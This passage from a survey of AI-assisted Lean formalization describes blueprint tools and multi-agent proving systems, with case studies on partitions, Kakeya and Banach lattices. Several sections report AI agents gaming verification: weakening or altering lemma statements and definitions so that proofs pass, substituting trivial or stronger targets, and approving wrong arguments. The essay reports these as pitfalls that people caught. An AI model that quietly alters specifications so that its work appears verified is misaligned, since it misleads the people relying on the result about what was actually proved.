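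Sharing a long proof gets harder when several agents work at once. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI co-mathematician* that a long chat soon becomes unusable if it mixes strategy, such as trying a fixed-point argument, with technical detail, such as a condition to verify on line 40. In their system, a Google DeepMind workspace for mathematicians, the user normally talks to one coordinating agent and opens the other agents' logs only when needed. The lasting record is a "working paper", a draft with margin notes that show where a claim came from or which lemma the reviewing agents still dispute. The system also records failed approaches so that nobody repeats them by accident.

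Conversation still matters in this system, especially at the start. In one session, the user asked for upper bounds on variants of the moving sofa problem, which concerns the largest shape that can get around a corner in a corridor. The coordinator asked which variant the user meant and whether any new bound would do, and the agents started only after the user approved written goals. All the proofs in this system are informal and no proof checker has verified them, so the margin notes are only the opinions of language models.

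Long transcripts are also bad for the models. Liu and colleagues' agent, described earlier, followed instructions badly once its context grew too long. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LeanMarathon*, list other problems that arise when agents spend many hours formalizing a research paper. An agent may change a definition and break proofs far away in the file. It may also repair a lemma by slightly changing its statement, so that everything built on it is formally correct but no longer leads to the intended theorem. In LeanMarathon, the agents' only shared memory is therefore one Lean file, which serves as a blueprint.

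### Where blueprints come from

A blueprint splits a long proof into nodes. Each node is a definition, lemma or theorem, written both in ordinary mathematical language and formally. Links show which nodes depend on which, and every node has a status, such as stated or proved.

People were using the word "blueprint" long before agents could write proofs. The Kepler conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74 percent of it. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved it in 1998, but the referees could not certify every part of a proof that relied on so much computer code. In 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof. The first step, described in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009), was to write a new proof on paper. This "blueprint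 edition" was far more detailed than the original, and writing it exposed an incomplete argument in the published proof. The team also moved about 200 lemmas of elementary geometry into a separate collection, because anyone could work on those without knowing the rest of the argument.

The blueprint for *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) kept changing while people formalized it. The lemma numbers kept shifting, so Hales and colleagues linked the text to the code by permanent identifiers. They made the chapters as independent as they could and broke long proofs into short lemmas, so that a large international team could work in parallel. They also corrected hundreds of small errors. The proof assistants checked the blueprint proof, so Hales and colleagues did not claim to have verified the original published proof.

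Lean's version of the idea is leanblueprint, a tool by Patrick Massot, who also wrote Verbose Lean. According to PyPI's *Lean blueprints*, the tool's documentation, it dates from 2020 and the Sphere Eversion Project, which formalized a proof that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing if its surface may pass through itself. Authors write the blueprint in LaTeX, the typesetting language that most mathematicians use, and add a few commands that refer to the Lean code. Here is part of a blueprint for a theorem slightly longer than the student's, that m² + n² is even when m and n are:

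```latex
\begin{lemma}\label{lem:square}
  \lean{even_square}
  \leanok
  The square of an even number is even.
\end{lemma}
\begin{proof}
  \leanok
  If $n = 2a$, then $n^2 = 2(2a^2)$.
\end{proof}

\begin{theorem}\label{thm:squares}
  \lean{sum_of_even_squares}
  \leanok
  If $m$ and $n$ are even, then $m^2 + n^2$ is even.
\end{theorem}
\begin{proof}
  \uses{lem:square, lem:sum}
  Both squares are even, so their sum is even.
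\end{proof}
```

The command `\lean` names the matching Lean declaration, `\leanok` marks a part as formalized, and `\uses` lists the results that a part relies on. The lemma is finished, but the theorem's proof lacks `\leanok`, so only its statement has been formalized. leanblueprint uses these commands to draw a graph in which blue nodes are ready to work on, orange nodes need more writing first, and green nodes are formalized.

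The mathematician Terence Tao called the effect "decoupling". People can prove one lemma without understanding the whole argument, and people who understand the argument can improve the blueprint without knowing how Lean works. The standard example, according to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), is the formal proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers whose sums overlap heavily. Tao and his collaborators used its blueprint to coordinate many contributors, some of whom were not experts in the subject.

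An agent with a fresh context and one small lemma also has most of what it needs in the node and the nodes it depends on. The planner still has to decide how large each node should be. The planning agent in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) has instructions to put one well-defined fact in each node, small enough that it doesn't take weeks and large enough that it doesn't clutter the graph. Zhang, Sun and colleagues also have their planner try to split the argument so that if one statement turns out to be wrong, as few others as possible have to change.

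### Keeping the plan in step with the proof

In leanblueprint, people type statuses (`\leanok`) and dependency links (`\uses`) by hand, so either can be wrong or out of date. The tool can check that every Lean name in the blueprint exists, but not that the links are right. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) reads both from the Lean code instead. Converting five existing projects revealed a node that no proof used, because a related theorem had replaced it, and a lemma that its blueprint wrongly showed as unused.

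Not everyone wants this step automated. In a December 2023 discussion on the Lean forum, Commelin and Massot defended typing links by hand. Commelin wanted an explicit record of the dependencies, and Massot said that leaving out automatic links was a deliberate feature. A good argument for their side is that a mismatch between typed links and links extracted from Lean can reveal a mistake, since the typed links record how the argument is supposed to go and the extracted ones record how the proof actually went.

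Tao found such a mistake in a project on the prime number theorem that had adopted LeanArchitect. An AI had written a proof of one lemma, and Lean accepted it, but the graph showed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas. The lemma's formal statement turned out to be wrong. Checking the graph usefully supplements the faithfulness tests described earlier because it needs no counterexample or second translation, but it requires knowing which lemmas the proof should use. LeanMarathon's agents write the intended links in prose, and a program rejects any edit that makes them differ from the links in Lean.

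A blueprint also shows where a proof is stuck. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 Pro plan a formal proof of a multivariable version of Taylor's theorem, which approximates smooth functions by polynomials. Aristotle, an automatic prover, then proved all but three of the plan's nodes. Some of the lemmas were false because the plan used Lean's `deriv` for a function that was differentiable only on an interval. Such a function may have no ordinary derivative at an endpoint, and Lean then sets `deriv` to 0. A person replaced `deriv` with `derivWithin`, which considers only the interval, and proved the remaining nodes by hand. Asking GPT-5 Pro to refine the plan had not reliably fixed such problems, partly because Aristotle returned little more than a list of unproved nodes.

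### Pointing at a step in MathCoPilot

*MathCoPilot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) makes the blueprint the main thing the person works with. The system divides the work among five agents. The theorem about m² + n² can illustrate how they cooperate.

The mathematician states the theorem, and the Brainstorm Agent proposes several strategies in ordinary language. One might be to write m = 2a and n = 2b and calculate, and another to show that the square of an even number is even and then add the two squares. The mathematician edits, merges or discards them and picks one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues leave this choice to the person because it depends most on mathematical taste.

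The Blueprint Agent turns the chosen strategy into a flowchart whose nodes have the status open, in progress or verified. The Formalizer Agent writes a Lean sketch with the same structure, which for the second strategy could be:

```lean
theorem sum_of_even_squares (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m ^ 2 + n ^ 2) := by
  have square_m : Even (m ^ 2) := by sorry
  have square_n : Even (n ^ 2) := by sorry
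  exact Even.add square_m square_n
```

Each `have` states an intermediate claim. Lean accepts the last line immediately, so before anyone has proved the two claims, the mathematician knows that they imply the theorem.

From here on, the mathematician clicks on a node instead of describing the step in a chat. They can ask why the step is there, change it, or have the Prover Agent try to prove it automatically. If the Prover Agent fails, the mathematician can run the whole cycle on that one node, with new strategies and a smaller blueprint, and keep splitting until every piece is easy enough to prove. The Formalizer Agent translates each finished node into Lean. At the end, the Aggregation Agent orders the nodes and writes them up as a continuous proof for a paper, alongside the Lean version.

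### What the MathCoPilot experiments tested

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested language models on mathematical tasks. They had no mathematicians as test users and list user studies as future work. Their experiments therefore can't show whether clicking on nodes is better than chatting.

The first experiment compared two ways of writing a proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 each tried 21 problems, mostly of undergraduate level, both ways. The models succeeded in 10 of 63 attempts when they worked directly from the formal statement, and in 20 of 63 when they first wrote a proof in ordinary language and then translated it into Lean. All three did better the second way, but six of the ten extra successes came from three problems on differentiation. No model solved any of the problems on integrals, on sequences and series, or in a mixed category either way. The doubling agrees with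 what Liu and colleagues found when they gave their agent an informal prover, though 21 problems is a small sample.

The most common reason for failure was that the Lean file still contained `sorry`, which happened in 42 of the 96 failed attempts. On one integral, all three models found the right method in ordinary language and then gave up on the Lean proof. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that a complete proof was impossible because Mathlib lacked the general theorem it needed.

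The second experiment ran MathCoPilot on 12 problems that GPT-5.4 had failed. It proved 9 in the first pass and a tenth after splitting the difficult part into smaller nodes. We can learn little about blueprints from the first nine successes, because GPT-5.4 had given only single answers, while MathCoPilot could also search for known results and revise its proofs after Lean's errors. Earlier sections showed how much revision alone can achieve. Repeating failed attempts also tends to solve a few problems by luck. Zhang, Liu and colleagues don't describe what, if anything, a person contributed to these runs.

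The tenth success is more informative. The problem was to describe, for large x, the integral

$$I(x)=-0.9\int_{-0.7}^{0.5}t^2\,e^{x\phi(t)}\,dt,$$

where φ is a fixed function that is largest at t = −0.7. When x is large, nearly all of the integral comes from near that point, and the benchmark's answer was that I(x) is approximately −0.10·e^(3.98x)/x. MathCoPilot's blueprint split the argument into twelve steps, which located the maximum, integrated by parts, bounded the leftover terms and estimated the constants. Lean accepted all of them, without the general theorem that Opus had considered indispensable for a very similar integral.

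But MathCoPilot did not prove the benchmark's formal statement, which was defective. The statement used x for two different things and required the integral to approach a fixed number, although the integral's size grows without limit. The models had pointed this out in some of their failed attempts. The rounded answer would not have been an exact theorem either, because the true exponent is about 3.9807, and at x = 10,000 the difference from 3.98 amounts to a factor of about a thousand. The final theorem therefore gives the exact formula, followed by bounds on the error in the rounded constants. That was the right decision, but the count of 10 out of 12 includes a problem whose target changed during the work.

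The third experiment used two theorems from the numerical analysis of partial differential equations, which describe things like waves and heat flow. One concerns a method that divides space into cells of width h and approximates a travelling wave in each cell by a polynomial of degree K. The theorem bounds the error by a constant times h^(K+1), so with straight-line pieces (K = 1), halving the cells cuts the bound to a quarter. The other bounds the error of a related approximation within a single cell. The models had 20 attempts, and Lean accepted 12:

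| Who wrote the formal statement | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | not tried |
| the model itself | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | not tried |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 failed to prove either theorem from GPT-5.4's formal statements, but they proved both from Claude's. GPT-5.4's statements contained declarations that did not work in the Lean version used, and only Claude repaired them. So the wording of the formal statement mattered more than which model wrote the proof.

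None of the 12 is a complete proof. Mathlib has little of the theory that these theorems need, so the models declared the hard analytical facts as axioms, and Lean checked only that each theorem follows from those axioms. The models used the axiom trick described earlier, but openly. A person would have to read the axioms to know what Lean established.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-5.4 a flawed proof of each of the two theorems and asked whether it was correct. Both models rejected both proofs and identified the actual mistakes. The first proof applied the method's central equation to the error, which involves the exact solution, but the equation holds only for functions made of polynomial pieces. The second treated the size of an error as a linear quantity, but a size doesn't change sign when the error does, as a linear quantity would. Identifying the mistakes is better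 evidence than the rejections alone, because a model that rejected everything would also have scored four out of four. The four cases can't show how often a model would reject a correct proof.

### Stepping in while Lea works

In MathCoPilot, the person mostly acts between the agents' steps. Lea, which Patel and colleagues described in November 2026, also lets the person act while the agents are running. Patel and colleagues based its design on surveys in which most mathematicians said they wanted to keep some control over formalization.

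Lea, a shared base for several applications, keeps a project's Lean files, instructions, accumulated notes and blueprint from one session to the next. Its main agent can hand limited tasks to helper agents. For example, a helper that searches for useful theorems can read the project but not change it, while one that tries out proofs can edit a proof and run Lean repeatedly. Each helper works in its own folder and has a fixed number of turns.

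LeaChat, the first application, shows the conversation next to the Lean file. While the agent works, the mathematician can edit the proof, approve or refuse an action the agent proposes, rewrite a node of the blueprint, or type a message that changes the strategy. If the agent had written `use a * b` in the even-numbers proof, the student could have changed the `*` to a `+` in the file without typing a message. Lea adds every intervention to the record the agent works from, so the next step builds on it.

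The record contains messages, edits, search results, the results of Lean's checks and the helper agents' work. Each time the proof changes, Lea saves a copy of the file and records whether the mathematician or an agent made the change. A reopened session therefore shows the same proof and check results. Lea uses Lean's latest check to determine whether a node is complete, so there is no hand-typed `\leanok` that could be out of date.

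### Marking theorems in a paper

Many mathematicians already have a document that lists the statements, their order and what each is for, namely the paper they are writing. LeaOverleaf, the second application, works inside Overleaf, a website where people write LaTeX documents together. The author marks a definition or theorem with comments that don't appear in the printed paper:

```latex
\begin{theorem}
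% lea: formalize label=divisor_le
% lea: uses={divides_def}
A divisor of $n$ is never larger than $n$.
\end{theorem}
```

LeaOverleaf builds a blueprint from these comments and can formalize a whole group of results in order. It won't start on a theorem until the results it depends on are complete. During these runs the agent doesn't ask for approval of each action, but the author can pause it or continue in the chat. Each result then gets a status in the paper:

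| Status | Meaning | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| formalized | the Lean file compiles without `sorry` | Lean |
| verified | the proof also passes SafeVerify's stricter checks | SafeVerify |
| disproved | Lean has checked a proof that the statement is false | Lean |
| audited | the formal statement expresses what the paper means | the mathematician |

In Patel and colleagues' divisor example, a paper defines "d divides n" to mean that n = dk for some k. The agent formalizes this for all integers, but the author meant natural numbers, so the author corrects the Lean definition, checks it again and marks it as audited. The run on the theorem then ends in "disproved", because 5 divides 0, as every number does, but is larger than 0. The mistake is in the paper, not the Lean, which is why Patel and colleagues count a disproof among the most useful results for someone revising a draft.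 The author adds the condition n ≥ 1, and the next run verifies the theorem.

When the author adds that condition, the earlier result becomes stale. LeaOverleaf detects this by storing a fingerprint of each statement, a short code computed from its text, its type, its dependencies and any guidance from the author. If any of these changes, so does the fingerprint, and LeaOverleaf marks the result as out of date. If the author revises a definition in Lean, LeaOverleaf rebuilds everything that depends on it and reports which results survived. Changing only the proof of a theorem need not affect the results that use it, because they rely on its statement.

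No program can set the audited mark, because the mark concerns what the author meant. The agent reports how well the Lean matches the paper, including any assumptions it added, but Patel and colleagues warn that this is a self-assessment and not an independent check. A person's audit can also be wrong, as the mistakes that AI models found in the reviewed *Annals of Mathematics* statements showed, so the mark records a person's judgment and doesn't prove that the Lean matches the paper. *Lean Atlas* instead lets users attach a level of confidence to each part of a project and filter the graph by it.

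Lea removes the audited mark if the annotation, the Lean code or any project file that it depends on changes. In the divisor example, the definition keeps its mark when the theorem changes, because the definition doesn't depend on the theorem. But the rule covers whole files, so a harmless edit to an unrelated lemma in the same file as a definition would presumably clear the marks on everything that uses the definition. In a large project, this could make people audit the same statements repeatedly, and they may stop reading them. It might be better to tie the mark only to the definitions that affect a statement's meaning, which Lean Atlas can already identify.

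### When each system lets the person in

| System | What the person and the agents share | When the person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| LeanMarathon | one Lean file with explanations | before a run, by supplying the target statements |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | a written plan | between runs, by revising the plan |
| MathCoPilot | a flowchart of proof steps | between steps, by choosing a strategy or editing and splitting nodes |
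| AI co-mathematician | a working paper | at any time, through the coordinating agent |
| LeaChat | a Lean file, a blueprint and a chat | at any time, including by editing the proof |
| LeaOverleaf | the paper itself | before a run through comments, during it by pausing, afterwards in the chat |

Corrections help most when they come early. If a definition is wrong, every lemma proved from it may be wasted, so LeanMarathon has a separate agent review the target statements before any proving starts. In its runs on two research papers, the agents then formalized all seven target theorems without help. But Patel and colleagues point out that in another run, where Mathlib lacked the necessary theory, LeanMarathon's output passed every structural check but established nothing mathematically. A person checking the work halfway through might have noticed the problem.

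Stepping in at any time also requires someone to be watching, and a run can last all night. Theo, a system that formalizes research papers, therefore does the riskiest part first. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, it writes any definitions that Mathlib lacks and tests them with small lemmas before it tries the main proof, so a person can inspect them early. No study has yet compared these arrangements. Lea's record of who changed what would make such a study fairly easy, and Patel and colleagues suggest it as future work. Their evidence is one case, a theorem about integer partitions that the next section describes.

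In *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents*, Cosme Llópez (2026) disagrees with MathCoPilot's approach and puts conversation first, reporting from experience that tools that replace it with buttons for launching background agents work poorly. Zhang, Liu and colleagues complain instead that people waste time in a chat explaining which step they mean. Both can be right, because clicking on a node is a quick way to show which step is wrong but a poor way to discuss why. LeaChat has room for both clicking and conversation.

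Cosme Llópez's other objection is that systems like MathCoPilot serve one person, while much research happens in groups. Colleagues never see what a mathematician and an agent work out in a private session. Lea also doesn't yet let several mathematicians work on one project at the same time. Prove2Me, the platform on which Anthropic's agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, lets many people contribute. A user posts a target theorem, sketches of the proof turn the missing lemmas into separate tasks, and other people's agents work on them. This is close to how Tao's volunteers worked, with people checking mainly the target statements. But Prove2Me doesn't preserve the discussions in which a group decides what to prove and how. Cosme Llópez proposes giving every message, document and Lean result a permanent address, so that a definition could link to the conversation in which the group chose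 it. A prototype called Stemma implements part of this.

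## What happened when mathematicians used these systems on research?

Four accounts of projects from 2026 are detailed enough to show what the people contributed. The systems' developers wrote three of them, and enthusiastic users wrote the fourth. None of the projects had a control group, so nobody knows how the same proofs would have gone with less conversation or none.

### Effective Brascamp–Lieb inequalities

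If a solid object casts shadows of areas A, B and C on the floor and on two adjoining walls, its volume is at most √(ABC), with equality for a box. The Brascamp–Lieb inequalities extend this kind of bound to integrals of functions in any number of dimensions, and each involves a constant that may be hard to compute. In November 2025 the mathematician Weikun He and a coauthor posted a preprint that gives an explicit, or "effective", bound on this constant. The team that built Numina-Lean-Agent, which included Weikun He, chose the preprint for its first test on research mathematics.

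Liu and colleagues report that the mathematician, a Lean expert, and the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, produced more than 8,000 lines of Lean in less than two weeks of intermittent collaboration. The two people steered the agent by writing hints and editing the blueprint. Without a blueprint, the agent tended to settle on an awkward formulation of the theorem and then get stuck.

The agent also edited the blueprint. When Lean showed that a step was false, vague or too large, the agent revised the plan and continued, sometimes after asking another model for a different way to split the argument. It added about 70 definitions, lemmas and theorems on its own initiative, some more detailed than anything the people had planned. But Liu and colleagues don't count the hints or the blueprint edits, so readers can't tell how much of the plan came from the two experts.

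The false lemma mentioned earlier, which the agent repaired by adding an assumption, concerned a space of dimension 0. The inequality failed there unless the parameter β was also 0, so the agent added β = 0 to the assumptions and left a comment about the change. This is fairly safe in a helper lemma, because Lean requires a proof of the new assumption wherever another proof uses the lemma. It would be riskier in the final theorem, since no later step in the project has to prove the assumption. The published main theorem assumes that the dimension isn't 0, so this case doesn't arise.

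Fixing the number conversions that had stopped the agent took knowledge of Lean, not inequalities, so it helped to have experts in both.

The agent usually wrote good Lean when it had to fill a small gap in a well-organized proof, but when it had to prove a whole lemma, its code was long and hard to read. Experts were still simplifying the code when Liu and colleagues described the project. Their paper contains only the statement of the main theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof, so readers could not check the 8,000 lines from the paper alone.

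### A partition identity in 28 messages

Lea's developers chose a much older theorem, which has a textbook proof that mostly consists of looking at a picture. A partition of a number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. Mathematicians draw a partition as rows of dots, one row for each part. Here is 5 + 4 + 2 + 1, a partition of 12:

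```
● ● ○ ○ ○
● ● ○ ○
○ ○
○
```

The black dots form the Durfee square, the largest square that fits into the top left corner, which here has side 2. The dots to its right form rows of 3 and 2, and the dots below it form rows of 2 and 1. The three parts have 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 dots in total. Any partition splits this way into a square of side s, a partition with at most s rows on the right, and a partition with rows no longer than s underneath.

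Turning a diagram on its side swaps rows and columns, so there are as many partitions of a number with at most s rows as with rows no longer than s. The right and bottom pieces therefore contribute the same factor to the count, and this gives the identity

$$1+p(1)X+p(2)X^2+\cdots=1+\frac{X}{(1-X)^2}+\frac{X^4}{(1-X)^2(1-X^2)^2}+\cdots,$$

where p(n) is the number of partitions of n. On the right, the term for squares of side s has X^(s²) on top and (1 − X)²(1 − X²)²⋯(1 − Xˢ)² below. For n = 4, the term with s = 1 contributes 4 and the term with s = 2 contributes 1, which makes five. The partition with the larger square is 2 + 2.

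Mathlib has a definition of partitions and a version of Euler's classical formula for counting them, but no diagrams and no Durfee squares. A mathematician described the argument above to LeaChat in a few informal messages, without uploading a paper. Patel and colleagues report that Lea, running GPT-5.5, then built a complete proof in three sessions, starting helper agents 38 times and using 24.7 million tokens. They don't report how many hours this took.

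The mathematician sent 28 messages and deliberately put little mathematics into them, to see what Lea would decide by itself. Most were confirmations. Lea proposed each new core definition, and the mathematician approved it. At the start, Lea asked whether its own representation of a partition was acceptable or whether it should look at Mathlib's definition, and the mathematician told it to use Mathlib's. That one-sentence answer meant that the finished theorem would be about the same partitions as the rest of the library.

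Only one message corrected a serious mistake. Near the end, a helper agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the target. In the exchange that Patel and colleagues reproduce, Lea proposed this theorem:

```lean
theorem genFun_eq_durfeeCoeff :
    Nat.Partition.genFun = PowerSeries.mk (fun n : ℕ => durfeeCoeff n)
```

The left side is the series whose coefficients are p(n). The right side is the series whose coefficients count the ways of assembling a square and two smaller partitions. So the theorem means that the picture works, but it contains no formula. The mathematician replied, "This is a valid statement, but not what we're after," and wrote out the formula with X^(s²) again. It was the longest message of the project. The final theorem is:

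```lean
theorem genFun_eq_tsum_qPochhammerInvNat_sq :
    Nat.Partition.genFun =
      ∑' k : ℕ, PowerSeries.X ^ (k * k) * qPochhammerInvNat k * qPochhammerInvNat k
```

Here `qPochhammerInvNat k` is the factor that both smaller partitions contribute, which is why it appears twice.

Lean could not have caught the mistake, because both theorems are true. The mathematician caught it quickly, with a message that repeated a formula exactly as an earlier message had given it. If the mathematician had put that formula into Lean at the start, with `sorry` as its proof, an automatic comparison of the statements would have exposed the switch.

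The finished development has four main files and follows the mathematician's outline closely. Patel and colleagues consider this an advantage over a fully autonomous run. That seems plausible, but they didn't try one. The code would still need tidying before it could be added to Mathlib.

### Kakeya and the changing design of Fuse

A ball of diameter 1 contains a needle of length 1 in every direction, but so do some sets with no volume. The three-dimensional Kakeya theorem limits how small these sets can be. If the set is compact (bounded, and containing its own edge), its Hausdorff dimension, which measures how fully a set fills space at fine scales, must be 3, the same as a solid ball's. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved this in 2025, and they followed it in 2026 with a streamlined version written with Larry Guth. From May to September 2026, a team at Project Numina, the organization behind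 Numina-Lean-Agent, formalized the streamlined version.

For most of that time the team used Numina Fuse, which Project Numina was still building. A Fuse project is an ordinary collection of Lean files with a blueprint. The user uploads the source papers and asks a coordinating agent for an outcome, such as "formalize Section 5". That agent calls on specialized agents. One drafts the blueprint and another reviews it. Two more draft and review the Lean statements. An "explorer" looks for existing results to reuse, and a "golfer" shortens proofs. Up to eight provers work at once, each on one lemma.

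The user can watch every edit in the chat and interrupt at any point, or close the browser and let the agents keep working. Changes enter the main version of the project only when a person merges them.

Fuse used a cheaper model for the provers than for the coordinator, because proof search was the largest expense. To see whether the provers needed an expensive model, Asher and colleagues gave seven models one attempt each at 52 lemmas from finished projects. The models proved between 45 and 52 of them, for 4 to 53 cents per proved lemma. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo proved all 52 at 8 cents each, while Claude Opus 4.8 proved 49 at 53 cents each. One attempt per lemma is too few to rank models with such similar scores, but it is enough to show that paying six times as much did not improve results on lemmas like these.

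Fuse's designs went out of date quickly. In March it was a single agent with Lean tools. It then became a fixed sequence of writers, reviewers and provers, where each stage had to finish before the next began and a person made the final check. Next the developers let the coordinating agent decide what to delegate, but didn't let it write proofs itself. Users chose one of three effort levels, which determined how far the system went before it stopped. Early in 2026 agents often gave up halfway through long tasks, and the effort levels prompted them to continue.

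As the models got better at finishing, the developers removed the effort levels. By September the coordinating agent could hand whole regions of the blueprint to as many as four agents like itself and carry on while they worked, but it still couldn't write proofs. Asher and colleagues admit that they measured almost none of these changes, so their history records what seemed necessary at the time but not whether the changes helped.

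#### Errors in the statements

According to Asher and colleagues, people contributed most by correcting statements. In one case, an agent that couldn't prove a lemma replaced it with a stronger, unprovable one, and a mathematician noticed during review. A lemma that is too strong can't produce a false theorem, but until someone notices the change, agents can build other proofs on it that look finished apart from one remaining `sorry`.

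People later found three more errors. One lemma had assumptions that nothing could satisfy, another was stronger in Lean than in the blueprint, and a third, about a quotient, was false as written. These errors led to the stricter instructions for Fuse's reviewing agents described earlier. The developers added the explorer because agents kept proving lemmas the project already had.

The stricter review still missed errors. One proposition in the paper concerns thin tubes packed into a plank, a flat box. The Lean version required the convex hull of the tubes, the smallest convex shape containing them all, to equal the plank. This is impossible, presumably because round tubes don't reach into the corners of a box. The proposition therefore applied to no case, but both the people and the reviewing agents missed the error. Claude Fable 5.1, released in late summer, found it by proving the proposition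 from the impossible assumption. The agent then repaired the statement, proved the new version and showed that its assumptions could be satisfied.

People caught errors that agents had introduced, and a newer model caught errors that people had missed. No one listed all the errors in the project, so the accounts don't show whether people or models were better reviewers.

#### Twelve days outside Fuse

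Fable 5.1 did this work outside Fuse. From 26 August to 7 September, one contributor directed Claude Code, mostly with the new model. Several agents worked in parallel, and another reviewed their work. The project gained about 592,000 lines of Lean in those 12 days, and the finished release has about 650,000.

Asher and colleagues estimate that about 35 percent of the lines came from other branches of the project, and that at most 288,000 were new, or about 25,000 a day. These estimates don't quite agree, since removing 35 percent of the 592,000 lines leaves about 385,000. Some of the copied code may well date from the months with Fuse, so we can't conclude from the line counts that one person and a swarm of agents did nine tenths of the project in 12 days.

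Asher and colleagues compare this pace with one of them using Fuse on a benchmark, where its agents wrote about 10,000 lines a day per session. The final phase produced lines two to five times as fast. But the benchmark work ran one session at a time, while the final phase ran many agents in parallel on a newer model, and more lines don't make a proof better. The final phase also started from definitions and main statements that people had mostly written and reviewed over the previous months. Asher and colleagues nevertheless concluded that people should no longer check every intermediate lemma.

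The project's main theorem takes one hard estimate from the paper as an explicit assumption, and its type is `StickyFrostmanHypothesis → KakeyaSetConjecture 3`. This is more transparent than declaring the estimate as an axiom, because anyone who reads the theorem sees the assumption. A separate team from Nankai University and ByteDance proved the estimate in Lean, and the released version combines the two proofs into a theorem without the assumption. A script rebuilds the whole library and confirms that the main theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

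### Mathematicians who verify their own papers

Mitchell Taylor and four colleagues work on phase retrieval and on Banach lattices, the abstract spaces used in part of that subject. Phase retrieval is the problem of reconstructing an object from measurements that record a signal's strength but not its phase. An X-ray detector, for instance, records only the intensity of the scattered rays. Some ambiguity always remains, because x and −x have the same absolute value. Mathematicians want to know whether the answer is otherwise unique and whether it is stable, meaning that small errors in the measurements cause only small errors in the reconstruction.

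De Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues used commercial models, mainly GPT-5.4 and 5.5 and several versions of Claude Opus, rather than building their own system. Their paper, *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), is the most open about failure of the accounts in this section.

They already had a proof of the result in their first Lean paper, from March 2026, and formalized it mainly to see whether they could. The proof depended on a compactness argument, which shows that something exists without constructing it, and this turned out to be extremely hard to formalize. They spent a good deal of time with the models looking for a simpler argument, and found a more elementary proof that gave more quantitative information, though they thought it perhaps less illuminating. They published both proofs.

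In the same month, during a one-week visit, they worked on a stability problem they had been stuck on. Over several turns of conversation, GPT-5.4 suggested a strategy for the main lemma but carried it out largely incorrectly. The mathematicians knew the problem well enough to see that the strategy was sound. They supplied their earlier notes, guided the model through the missing details, and had a Lean proof in less than 72 hours.

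Generalizing the result took much longer. De Dios Pont and colleagues went one step at a time, giving the model the verified proof from the last step, working out the next case with it, and checking that case in Lean before going on. This took about six weeks. They estimate that writing the proof by hand would have taken about as long, but they found this way more instructive and enjoyable. Taylor values such verified "checkpoints" for long papers in which five or six parts have to fit together at the end, since a mistake in one can otherwise surface very late.

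For another paper they needed a counterexample that depended on topology, which none of them knew well. GPT-5.4 helped them find one, and checking it in Lean gave them confidence they couldn't get from their own expertise. The hard part this time was the theorem's statement, which at first only a Lean expert could have understood. They rewrote it until it was much simpler, and this led them to new examples and equivalences.

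The group intensively reviewed only the statements and the definitions behind them. They kept these separate from the proofs and explained them in each paper. They also chose problems whose statements would be easy to read in Lean. This method let Lukas Liehr, who had not used Lean three months earlier, verify one of the papers with almost no guidance. More experienced members then checked that the formal theorem was the right one.

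To learn to read statements, members of the group played a game in which a model gave them two Lean translations of a theorem and they had to find the subtle error in one of them. Liehr and colleagues recommend the game to beginners and give a basic set of prompts for formalizing any paper of fewer than 150 pages that depends on nothing outside Mathlib. The special workflows they had needed in February and March were largely unnecessary by November.

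#### What went wrong

De Dios Pont and colleagues write that most of the time the models made no progress and produced nonsense, and that they rarely wrote anything reliable longer than five to ten pages. Some wrong proofs looked right except for one line. Five separate agents once approved essentially the same argument, which was completely wrong. Agents that run on similar models probably miss the same errors, so five approvals from them are much weaker evidence than five independent reviews.

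Many errors were false statements that closely resemble true ones. For example, in some infinite-dimensional spaces, every sequence that converges in a certain weak sense is bounded. A model repeatedly made the same claim about nets, which generalize sequences, but it is false for them. An expert reading quickly could easily miss the error, but Lean would not accept a proof of the false version.

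Lean is less help when the error lies in someone else's paper. A model once offered a proof of a major conjecture about Banach lattices. Its reasoning was correct, but it relied on a published result, and mathematicians who read the source found a gap in that result's proof. Someone formalizing such an argument might assume the published result, and Lean would then accept the rest of the proof. De Dios Pont and colleagues warn that partial formalizations can mislead for this reason.

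The group also found that it was not unusual for the models to change definitions slightly, in ways that made the theorems much easier to prove. They built a shared library so that people could check each definition once and reuse it. Muñoz-Lahoz (2026), in *The Banach lattice Lean library*, describes asking the model only for definitions and results close to what the library already contained, so that it had no design decisions to make. Muñoz-Lahoz generally didn't read the proofs. After about two months of part-time work by one person, the library could support three research-level results, including the solution of an open problem.

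Muñoz-Lahoz had pointed the model towards the usual proof of a basic theorem about vector lattices (a class of ordered spaces that includes Banach lattices). Under this theorem, any identity built from sums, multiples, maxima and minima that holds for real numbers also holds in every vector lattice. The model instead used a more elementary proof that doesn't need the axiom of choice and works in more cases than the intended one.

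#### How quickly this became easy

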